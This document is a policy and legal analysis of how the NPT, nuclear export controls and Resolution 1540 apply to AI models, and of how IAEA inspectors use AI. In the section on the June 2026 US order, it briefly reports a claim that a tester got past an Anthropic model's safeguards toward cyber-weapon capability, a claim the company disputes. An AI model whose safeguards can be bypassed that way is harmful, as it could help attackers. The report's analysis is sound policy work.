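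The test for control is strict. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and equipped them, because it had not directed the particular operations. By that standard, an American or Chinese AI company's answers to a foreign engineer would not normally count as its government's conduct unless officials had told the company to help. Approving an export does count as a government's conduct, and so does a state weapons laboratory sharing its model.

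A state might still be at fault for failing to stop a company from causing harm. Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. Its classic source is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines, and that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

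The NPT's text offers little support for this argument. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar clause, but Articles I and II of the NPT do not. A duty of due diligence would have to come from general international law or from the requirement to carry out treaties in good faith.

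Even so, a nuclear-weapon State that knew a company on its territory was helping a foreign bomb programme, and could stop it but did nothing, would struggle to argue that it was not assisting "in any way". The United States would find it especially hard to claim that it lacked the legal power to act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that US secrecy rules for weapon design rest on the Atomic Energy Act, which covers "all data" on the subject. But due diligence requires reasonable effort, not success, and it would not make a government responsible for every harmful conversation.

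### Does the helper have to know?

Article I does not contain the word "knowingly", but it is natural to read "assist" as requiring at least some awareness, because the words next to it, "encourage" and "induce", both suggest purpose. Without such a limit, a state university could breach the treaty by publishing a physics paper that a weapons designer later found useful.

In practice, governments have given weight to whether a state knew it was aiding a weapons programme. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 centrifuge parts called ring magnets to A. Q. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. The United States decided against sanctions, saying it had no evidence that China's government had wilfully aided Pakistan's weapons programme. The decision is weak evidence of what Article I means, because it was made under American law and Washington had diplomatic reasons to avoid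 a quarrel.

A company that sells a general model to millions of customers does not know what each of them is doing. It may learn about one of them when a filter flags a conversation and an employee reads it, but its government does not find out until someone reports it. A rule that depends on actual knowledge therefore rewards companies and governments that do not look. A rule based on what they should have known would reduce that reward.

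In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ held that a state is complicit only if it knows what the people it helps are about to do, but can breach its duty to prevent genocide if it was aware, or should have been aware, of a serious danger. American officials who test AI models for nuclear risks may learn that a model is dangerous in general without knowing of any customer who misuses it. That knowledge might be enough to breach a duty to prevent, but probably not to count as assistance. The NPT has no express duty to prevent, so the lower standard is hard to apply to it.

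Publishing an open-weight model is even further from forbidden assistance because the developer, like the publisher of a textbook, makes it available to everyone and has no particular country in mind. The case would be different if a nuclear-weapon State trained a model on its own warhead data and published it, knowing that a particular weapons programme was waiting for it.

### Five cases

The table applies these readings to five situations. The treaty's gaps are widest for suppliers in states without nuclear weapons and for users who do not work for a state.

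| Who helps whom | Article I | Article II |
|---|---|---|
| A company in a nuclear-weapon State helps a foreign weapons programme | Bars the home state from helping; seldom makes it answer for the company | Bars a recipient that is a non-nuclear party from seeking or receiving the help |
| A company in a non-nuclear-weapon State does the same | Does not apply to the home state | Bars the recipient as above; does not bar anyone from giving help |
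| An AI model advises a non-state group | Bars giving the group a weapon, but not advice | Does not apply to the group |
| A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty takes or gives help | Bars nuclear-weapon States from helping it | Does not bind it |
| One nuclear-weapon State helps another | Bars the transfer of weapons or control, but not advice | Does not apply |

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so Article I at least binds their home governments. Article II is stricter with the recipient because it does not specify who must give the forbidden assistance. Asking a foreign company's chatbot how to build a warhead could therefore count as seeking it, even if the model refused. A state less clearly seeks assistance when its engineers query an open-weight model on their own computers, which is more like using a tool they already have. Their work could still count as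 manufacture under Foster's purpose test.

If the company were Canadian or South Korean, Article II would not stop it, or even its government, from helping another country's programme. General international law fills part of this gap. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state break a rule that binds them both. This would apply if South Korea's government helped another non-nuclear party build a bomb, but not if it helped Pakistan, which never promised not to build one.

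Neither article covers a terrorist or criminal who gets advice from a model, unless he is working for a state. The drafters banned handing over a finished weapon to anyone, but they thought of assistance as something one government gives another. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 deals with non-state groups separately.

India, Pakistan and Israel count as non-nuclear-weapon States under the treaty's definition. Article I forbids assistance to "any" such state, whether or not it is a party, so the United States may not help India design warheads, with or without AI. But the NPT does not restrict what these three countries supply to others. An Indian or Israeli government laboratory could let another country's weapons programme use its best AI model without breaking the treaty, though both governments say they oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea's position depends on whether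 its withdrawal from the treaty was valid.

The treaty allows nuclear-weapon States to advise one another. The United States has shared weapon design information with Britain since 1958. From the 1970s, American experts also listened to French designers describe their plans and told them which ideas would not work, a method known as "negative guidance". An AI model trained on American test data could give similar guidance, and Article I would not forbid the United States to share it with Britain or France. Hood reports that Sri Lanka told the 1985 Review Conference that it understood Article I to rule out transfers between nuclear-weapon States, and asked for a final document to record this. The text of Article I does rule out transfers of warheads between these States, but its ban on assistance does not cover help to another nuclear-weapon State.

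### Could software transfer control of a weapon?

Article I also forbids nuclear-weapon States to transfer "control" over their weapons, a term the treaty does not define. A state that uses its own software to automate part of a launch decision may be acting recklessly, but it has not transferred control to a recipient, because the software belongs to the state.

The question is more open if an outside company runs the software. A company can be a recipient, and Hood considers two dictionary definitions of control. The first is "to exercise restraining or directing influence over" something. A foreign supplier would have such influence if it could switch off a system on which launch orders depended. The second, "to have power over", suggests a stricter test, which a supplier that only maintained the software would probably not meet.

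Sharing AI decision support with allies revives a 1960s dispute over whether allies may take part in nuclear decisions. In April 1967, the United States told the Soviet Union that the treaty did not deal with "allied consultations and planning on nuclear defense", provided that no weapons or control changed hands. According to Hood, the Soviets never explicitly agreed. Britain's delegate argued that proliferation occurs only when a non-nuclear state can fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear state's concurrent decision. India and other non-aligned countries wanted a much stricter ban, and several objected to allies having any part in nuclear decisions. Hood concludes that neither the treaty's text nor the parties' later practice settles whether such joint decision-making is lawful.

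Under the British test, NATO members could share a system that recommends nuclear targets as long as an American decision remained necessary. Under the stricter view, the allies' influence over the system would count as a degree of control. AI strengthens that view somewhat, because data or settings supplied by an ally could shape every recommendation without anyone noticing, whereas officials can overrule an ally's objection in a meeting. Yet the same reasoning would make a shared radar warning a transfer of control, which goes too far. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found no governance framework that deals solely with AI and nuclear weapons, so the parties have no newer text to guide them.

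The law is clearer if an ally can fire the weapon on its own. The United States has maintained that the treaty would no longer apply once a decision to go to war had been made. Hood rejects this, partly because the 1985 Review Conference agreed on the need to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". If she is right, the United States would breach Article I by letting software automatically unlock American bombs for allied crews when a war began.

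## Do nuclear export controls reach software and model weights?

Nuclear export controls cover some software and technical advice, but probably not a general-purpose AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A government can still require a licence if an exporter plans to send such a model to a nuclear weapons programme. That requirement probably no longer applies once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

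Export controls matter because the treaty's duty not to assist another country's weapons programme binds only the five nuclear-weapon States. Many other countries export nuclear goods, and their export laws are often the main legal barrier to suppliers assisting a foreign weapons programme.

### From the treaty to the control lists

Article III.2, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, lists only physical things, namely nuclear material and the equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it. This suits inspectors, who can measure uranium and seal a container but cannot do the same with a design or a computer program.

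The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so supplier states wrote their own list. Fifteen of them met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and the committee named after him now has 39 members. In a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) says its list covers reactors and the plants and equipment for making fuel, enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and producing heavy water. Diplomats call it the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The committee has never added software or know-how to the list, which it last amended in November 2025 to clarify the entries on heavy water.

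The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls go further than the Zangger Committee's. The Group first met in 1975, after India's nuclear test showed that a country could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. It now has 48 member governments, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the Group's account of its work. Part 1 of its guidelines, from 1978, has a trigger list close to the Committee's but adds related technology and software. Part 2, from 1992, covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as precise machine tools and very strong steel. The Group wrote Part 2 after Iraq bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to make equipment on the trigger list.

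The guidelines are not legally binding, though VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) calls them the globally recognised standard. Each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own licences.

### What counts as technology or software

Part 1 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), defines technology as "specific information required for" the development, production or use of a listed item. This information can be technical data, such as blueprints and formulae, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting. "Development" includes design research and design analysis, so the controls apply before anyone builds the item. Part 2 uses the same definition.

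The two definitions once differed. Nonproarchive's *Pages 80-81 from FCO 177-1350* (2023) summarises a letter, apparently from the early 1990s, whose writer wanted the stricter wording of Part 2 used in Part 1. The writer argued that specific information about equipment can be worth more to a country seeking nuclear weapons than the equipment itself. That argument is stronger now that an AI model can supply some of the information.

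Software means one or more programs, each a sequence of instructions for a computer. Part 1 controls software "especially designed or prepared" for a listed item. Part 2, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), instead lists particular kinds of software, all for particular machines. One entry concerns frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors, including those in centrifuges. Some manufacturers sell frequency changers with software that holds them below the controlled performance level, so Part 2 also controls any software or encryption key specially designed to remove that limit.

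Neither part controls technology or software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on its further spread. Both exempt information from basic scientific research that has no specific practical aim. Part 2 also exempts software on general retail sale that buyers can install without much help.

Since 2004 the Group has also asked its members to pass "catch-all" laws. These require a licence for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", which includes research, design and manufacture. The definition does not mention uranium enrichment, so a government would have to connect a secret enrichment plant to a bomb before it could use this rule to stop a company from sending the plant an AI model.

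### Four items and how the rules apply to them

Part 1 covers simulation software written specifically to design reactor cores or enrichment plants, because both are on the trigger list. It does not cover general fluid simulation programs, even if reactor designers use them, or OpenMC, a neutron simulation program that anyone can download. Part 2 has a section on components for nuclear explosives, but its software entry is "None". Governments therefore have to rely on the catch-all rule and their own secrecy laws to control a program that simulates a bomb.

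The weights of a general model are hard to fit into either definition. Weights are numbers rather than instructions, and the program that runs them is often short and public. Even if a court accepted that weights were software, a general model is not designed especially for a reactor or a centrifuge. The weights are not "specific information required for" a listed item either, since an engineer can build the item without them. That leaves only the catch-all rule, which depends on the exporter or the government suspecting what the buyer intends.

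*A model fine-tuned on controlled data.* Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model on confidential centrifuge drawings to help its own engineers. If the model can reproduce the drawings, its weights store technical data, and the guidelines cover technical data recorded on any medium. The company has also adapted the model specifically for a listed item. This is the strongest of the four cases for control. It is weaker if the model cannot reproduce any drawing but gives better advice because it has learned from them, and the guidelines contain no test for that situation.

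An AI model's answer given over the internet counts as technology if it contains unpublished, specific information that someone needs to develop a listed item, even if the company sends no file or machine abroad. In 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed advice for governments on controlling such intangible transfers, which appears among its *Good Practices*. National rules can be strict. Canada generally considers that a transfer has occurred when people abroad can access and review controlled technology stored on a Canadian computer, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Export Controls in the Clouds*.

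Most of what a chatbot says about nuclear engineering is already public and therefore exempt from export controls. But a strong model, even one trained only on public sources, can also work out a design that nobody has published, and the public-domain exemption would not cover that design. A company could therefore export controlled technology without knowing it had any, and without an employee ever reading it.

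### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Oddly, the public-domain exemption means a company would need a licence to send a fine-tuned centrifuge model to one foreign laboratory, but not if it had already published the model's weights for anyone to download.

A government could object that the exemption covers only technology that someone "has" already made available, so the first upload of a controlled model is an unlicensed export. That would give it grounds to punish the developer, but it could not recover the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone who later passed on a copy could claim the exemption.

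Whether the controls cover an open-weight model also depends on its terms of publication. Copyright alone does not take software out of the public domain, but some developers also limit who may redistribute their models. Those models might not meet the Group's definition of public domain and so might remain controlled, while a model published without conditions would fall outside the controls. The retail exemption does not settle the question because it was written for software sold from stock in shops.

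### What Resolution 1540 adds

The NPT and the suppliers' lists mainly concern trade with states. In 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 to deal with terrorists, smugglers and other people who do not act for a government. It binds every UN member, including those outside the NPT.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against helping or financing them. These duties do not depend on a list of controlled goods. If an employee of an AI company knowingly helped a terrorist group design a bomb, that should be a crime under the law of the employee's country, even if every fact in the design was public.

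Resolution 1540 also requires states to have domestic controls, including export controls, over related materials. This partly fills the gap that Article II leaves for suppliers in states without nuclear weapons. But the resolution defines related materials by reference to existing treaties, supplier arrangements and national lists. If those omit model weights, the resolution does not clearly require anyone to control them. It also lets each state judge which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", so a state could argue that it has complied without regulating AI.

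### The American order of June 2026

The United States has already used export law to restrict AI models, though apparently for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within about a day. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

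The government did not publish its legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The department's letter of 26 June supports this conclusion, because it used the regulations' standard language in stating that the listed organisations no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" the technology (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

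Whether the regulations allowed the order is less clear. Rozenshtein thought the regulations fitted weights best, since weights are an actual piece of technology, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. He thought the regulations might also cover particular dangerous answers. Using a model on someone else's computer has not traditionally counted as an export, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department has said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it. The essay also says the control list had no suitable entry for weights, because the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

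None of the public explanations involved nuclear risk. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a tester had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order is still relevant to the NPT because the United States also uses the Export Administration Regulations to apply the Group's dual-use list. If American officials concluded that a model could help a weapons programme, they could try the same method without waiting for other countries to agree. The method would work only on models that a company hosts itself, not on open-weight models.

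The order also showed how much discretion this method gives officials. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order expressly barring mandatory licensing of AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls in practice created a licensing system anyway. A critic quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* objected that export law is "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

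### Should the lists cover AI?

Supporters of extending the lists can point out that the Group changed its rules in 1992 and 2004 when they proved too narrow. Its group of technical experts may be asked to check whether the lists take account of emerging technologies. In *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), the eleven countries of the Vienna Group of Ten asked the NPT's parties to reaffirm that suppliers should review the trigger list regularly for advances in technology. The Australia Group, which does similar work for chemical and biological weapons, has discussed the risks of AI at its annual meeting, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

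The main objection is that the most useful models are general-purpose tools. The Group tries to limit its dual-use entries to items that are both significant for weapons and possible to control. A machine tool is covered if it can cut to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. No comparable measurement separates a model that could help a weapons programme from one that helps millions of people write software. An entry based on general ability would cover nearly every leading model and add to complaints that suppliers deny technology to developing countries.

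Enforcement would also be hard. A company or a thief can copy weights abroad in hours, without passing the customs officers who can stop a crate of steel. Licensing every foreign user of a hosted model would mean checking millions of people, and Anthropic could not even sort its users by nationality.

Any change would need the agreement of all 48 governments, including the United States, Russia and China. The process is slow even for uncontroversial changes. Slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented during the Review Conference list only one change from 2025, an adjustment to the entry for turboexpanders, a type of cooling machine. Governments then need time to change their own laws, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* describes changes agreed in June 2019 and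 June 2022 that the United States adopted only in August 2023.

A narrower entry would be more likely to be adopted. It could cover models trained on controlled nuclear data or adapted specifically to design listed equipment, much as the entry for frequency changers covers software that unlocks a particular machine. Few companies would need a licence, and governments could argue that it only clarified existing rules. But it would not cover the general models that could save a weapons programme the most engineering time.

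## Can international inspectors use AI, and can AI defeat them?

International inspectors already use AI, mainly to review surveillance footage faster. It is much less useful for finding secret nuclear plants, which are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. A state could use AI to forge evidence or to design a weapon where inspectors don't look, but no case of either is publicly known, and keeping inspectors out is a simpler way to defeat them.

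### How safeguards work

Non-nuclear-weapon States carry out Article III.1 by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors check the declaration. Three of the treaty's non-nuclear members had no such agreement in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA's annual report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). According to *EU Statement Agenda Item 5c Safeguards*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, which leaves one member without an agreement in force.

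Inspectors work much like auditors. For each accounting period they compare what a facility should hold with what it does hold:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

At a power reactor, the difference between the amount of nuclear material in the records and the amount found on site should be zero, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. At a plant that handles nuclear material as liquid or powder, the difference is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA's statisticians then have to judge whether it is too large for measurement error to explain.

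International inspectors use the "significant quantity" as a benchmark, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goals set how quickly it wants to detect the loss of that much. These are traditionally one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to process much further.

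This method works less well at large plants. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the annual accounts alone could not reveal the loss of one. Inspectors therefore measure more often, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody removed material between measurements. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

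Accounting can show that a state's declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. Over the next two years, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for checks on the "correctness and completeness" of declarations (IAEA, *State Level Safeguards Concept Report*, 2013). In 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that helps inspectors look for what a state has left out. Under it, the state must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and sample dust for traces of nuclear material.

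The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Where a state has both a safeguards agreement and a protocol, the IAEA can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others, according to EEAS. The Vienna Group of Ten wanted the Review Conference to affirm that the two agreements together are the "current verification standard" under Article III.1, but the article does not mention a protocol.

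### What inspectors do not watch

The IAEA's powers cover nuclear material and the industry that produces it. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must declare a government project to develop a new centrifuge even if the project has not yet used uranium. It does not have to declare purely theoretical research, and the protocol's definition of fuel-cycle research excludes weapon design. No safeguards agreement requires a state to declare a data centre, the programs that run there or the AI models it has trained.

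A government could therefore have AI agents simulate an implosion bomb without breaking any safeguards reporting rule, even if the work breached Article II. Inspectors can ask about weapons research when they find evidence of it, as they did for years in Iran. But states disagree about how far the IAEA may insist on answers when it cannot show a link to nuclear material.

AI could also disrupt how the IAEA plans inspections. For many states, its analysts estimate how long the country would need to complete each possible route to weapons material. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if it would take two to five years, and long term if it would take more than five. Shorter routes get more inspection. The IAEA says the estimates use standard assumptions about the industry, equipment and knowledge a secret plant would need. If AI made up for missing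 knowledge, a medium-term route might become near term without any visible change in the country's factories. The IAEA reassesses countries' technical capabilities from time to time, so it could correct for this, but only if it had some idea of how much time AI saves.

### What the IAEA uses AI for

Inspectors' most advanced use of AI is in reviewing surveillance video. Older review software compares successive pictures and flags movement, so a passing worker can set it off. The IAEA's newer system recognises objects. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes how neural networks were trained to spot the heavy casks that carry spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. The software marks likely cask movements and fills in part of a report, and an inspector then decides what happened.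 The developers found its accuracy "far superior" to that of motion detection, though their abstract gives no error rates. By June 2025 the IAEA had authorised this kind of analysis at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

The best published figure comes from Euratom, which runs the European Union's safeguards system alongside the IAEA's. A tool that Euratom's inspectors trained cut the events needing close review at an installation from 700 to 11 over six months, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, the European Commission's science service, developed the tool and says it still catches everything that matters. The IAEA plans to add the tool to its review software.

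A 98 per cent cut in labour does not show how likely the software is to catch a diversion. Inspectors can check that it finds routine cask movements, because these happen often, but they have hardly any footage of real diversions to test it on. One way round this is to train a model only on normal activity and have it flag whatever looks different. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built such a detector and passed it to the IAEA, according to *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL* (Shoman, 2024). It might catch a method of diversion that nobody had foreseen, but it may also raise a false alarm over an unusual repair.

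Open-source analysis is the other area where the IAEA uses AI daily. The agency collects scientific papers, news reports and trade data, and uses machine learning to find and rank the items worth an analyst's time. The analyst then decides whether each item is relevant. The agency reports that this saves effort but gives no figures for how much relevant material the software misses.

The IAEA's use of AI on satellite imagery is further behind. The agency bought more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025 and can now choose many of them directly from a supplier's online catalogue, but people still do most of the analysis. In January 2025, 30 outside experts met the agency's staff at a workshop in Vienna. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), includes advice to develop internal benchmarks for models that analyse satellite images. That suggests the agency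 did not yet have a reliable way to measure how well such models work on nuclear sites.

Machine learning on measurement data also appears to be mostly experimental. Spent fuel gives off gamma rays and, under water, a blue glow called Cherenkov light. A model can learn from simulations what both should look like. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) reported that such models were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but not accurate enough to work autonomously. The IAEA has since authorised a partly autonomous robot that floats across storage ponds and records the glow, but its material accounts still rest on conventional statistics.

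| Task | Stage | Published performance |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cask movements in IAEA video | In use at some facilities | More accurate than motion detection; no error rates |
| Reviewing Euratom video | Spreading across the EU | 700 events cut to 11 in six months |
| Sorting open-source information | In routine use, with analysts checking | No figures |
| Analysing satellite images | Mostly manual; AI at an early stage | No figures |
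| Checking spent fuel measurements | Trials | Sometimes equal to traditional instruments in 2021 |
| Answering staff questions with an offline chatbot | In use for office work | No figures |

The IAEA held its first symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025, but it added little to this record. More than 250 organisations took part, according to *IAEA hosts landmark symposium* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025). They mostly discussed how reactors could power data centres and how AI could help the nuclear industry. *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*, in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, mentions safeguards only as a standard that the industry should maintain. A month later, in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) still judged many of the IAEA's AI projects to be at an early stage.

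### Why most alarms would be false

Secret plants are much harder to find than casks because they are so rare. Suppose the IAEA used software to scan satellite images of about 1,700 places every month for a year, or roughly 20,000 site-months, and undeclared nuclear activity was visible in two of those site-months. Suppose the software detected 95 per cent of real cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent ones. These numbers are invented, but a detector with those error rates would be very good.

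- Real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200
- Share of alarms that are real: 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 200) ≈ 0.9 per cent

So the inspectors would get about 202 alarms, of which two would be real. An alarm would still raise the chance of undeclared activity at that place from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. That would justify having an analyst look at the picture, but it would be very weak grounds for accusing a government.

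Analysts could handle four alarms a week. If each took three working days to resolve, the year's alarms would occupy about three people. Alarms that analysts cannot resolve from their desks are harder to deal with, because the IAEA then has to ask the state for an explanation or a visit. Governments would soon tire of such requests if nearly all of them proved unfounded, and analysts who had dismissed a hundred false alarms might well dismiss the next alarm too quickly.

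A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. With the same error rates, it would leave 1.8 real alarms and 2 false ones, so almost half would be real. A single detector could match this result only if its false-alarm rate fell to about 1 in 10,000 with no loss of sensitivity. But two programs analyzing the same image are not independent, because the same odd-looking warehouse may trigger a false alarm in both. Dust samples from the site would be a much better second check, but inspectors need access to collect them.

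The assumption of 95 per cent sensitivity is also generous. Developers would measure sensitivity on known plants, but a state building a new one would try to disguise it. Even at 95 per cent, the software would have about a one in ten chance of missing at least one of the two cases.

None of this is much of a problem for video review. Operators move casks regularly, so many alarms are real, and an inspector can dismiss a false one by watching a short clip.

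### Taking a finding to the Board

The IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. Its members include the accused state's friends as well as its rivals, so inspectors need evidence that a sceptical government can check.

Iran offers an example of such evidence. According to Lennon, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and that Iran had not explained them credibly despite years of consultations. Because the particles are physical objects, more than one laboratory can analyse them. The IAEA's network includes laboratories in China, Russia, Brazil and the United States, so a government that distrusts one laboratory's result can look to another's.

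An alarm from a neural network is harder to check in this way. The developers may be able to show that the model is usually right, but not why it flagged a particular building. Board members can watch a piece of video that the model has flagged, but there may be nothing comparable to show them if it has combined trade records, publications and images into a single suspicion score. Participants in the IAEA workshop favoured small, transparent models for some tasks, and language models that refer the reader to source documents. They also concluded that AI cannot replace inspectors or "recommend safeguards conclusions".

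The IAEA could use an AI alarm to decide where to look and then present only the physical evidence to the Board. That would deal with most of the problem of proof. The accused state would still ask why inspectors had picked that site, and a full answer might expose confidential material, such as another country's intelligence or a company's trade secrets.

Confidentiality also makes the models harder to build. States give the IAEA sensitive information on the understanding that the agency will protect it, so the IAEA cannot simply send camera footage to a commercial AI company. It runs its chatbot offline for the same reason. The Joint Research Centre had to develop Euratom's tool under tight security restrictions, and the tool's models start from limited data. A finished model may also need protection, because someone who obtained it might be able to recover details of the footage it was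 trained on.

Much of the technology comes from a few rich members. American national laboratories helped design the IAEA's video system, and the European Commission is supplying another part of it. A country with few AI specialists would struggle to audit software that flagged one of its buildings. Countries with their own satellites and strong AI models can search a rival's territory and take what they find to the IAEA. The agency is allowed to use information from member states but has to verify it, and with AI the number of such tips could grow much faster than the number of inspectors.

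### Forgery and refusal

Inspectors dealt with forged evidence long before generative AI. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Those forgeries were crude. AI can now produce far more convincing documents, images and recordings in large quantities.

Forgery is a much greater threat to evidence that reaches the IAEA from outside, such as leaked papers, social media posts and tips from governments, than to evidence the agency gathers itself. The IAEA's cameras protect their data against tampering, its inspectors collect their own samples, and it can buy satellite images directly from the supplier. A state could use fakes to hide its own activities or to frame an enemy. It could also publish so much misleading material that the IAEA's software kept flagging it for analysts to investigate.

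Real evidence may also become easier to deny. During the Middle East war of 2026, fact-checkers found that Iran's embassy in Austria had published an image made with Google's AI, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*. In the same war, the chatbot Grok wrongly told users for hours that a genuine picture was old. Neither case involved nuclear inspections, but a government could exploit the same confusion about what is real to dismiss an awkward satellite photograph. Inspectors can protect themselves by recording where each piece of evidence came from and never basing a conclusion on evidence they cannot trace.

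So far, refusing access has done far more damage to safeguards than any forgery. Iran restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. In October, Grossi said that Iran did not seem to be enriching uranium but that his agency had detected renewed movement at its sites, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium* (2025). Because inspectors could not enter freely, the agency was relying on satellites. In January 2026 it warned Iran that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access, as the IAEA (2026) later told its Board. By June, the agency could draw no conclusion about material at key Iranian facilities, including the stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Better image analysis would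 not have changed that, because a satellite photo of a tunnel entrance doesn't show how much uranium is inside.

### Can technical work keep politics out?

Some researchers hope that safeguards could give the treaty's members a way to discuss AI without quarrelling. Alvira (2025) observes in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* that nuclear-weapon States will resist any detailed discussion of AI in their arsenals. She argues that all parties should want safeguards to be efficient, and the IAEA is already using AI for that purpose. Starting with a narrow technical subject like this might build enough trust for them to discuss more sensitive ones later.

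This has some support. Several delegations at the 2025 Preparatory Committee asked for more attention to the benefits of emerging technologies, and El Salvador spoke of their "duality". GCSP's *Chair's Summary U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts identified the detection of neutrinos, particles that operating reactors emit in huge numbers, as a possible area of cooperation on safeguards.

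Alvira writes that "AI is political" and expects many non-nuclear-weapon States to be wary of strengthening non-proliferation while disarmament is stalled. She also asks who would be accountable for an error, and how the IAEA could show that its algorithms do not discriminate between countries. She suggests keeping some of the most technical questions out of the treaty's meetings, since discussing them there could cast doubt on tools that the IAEA is still exploring.

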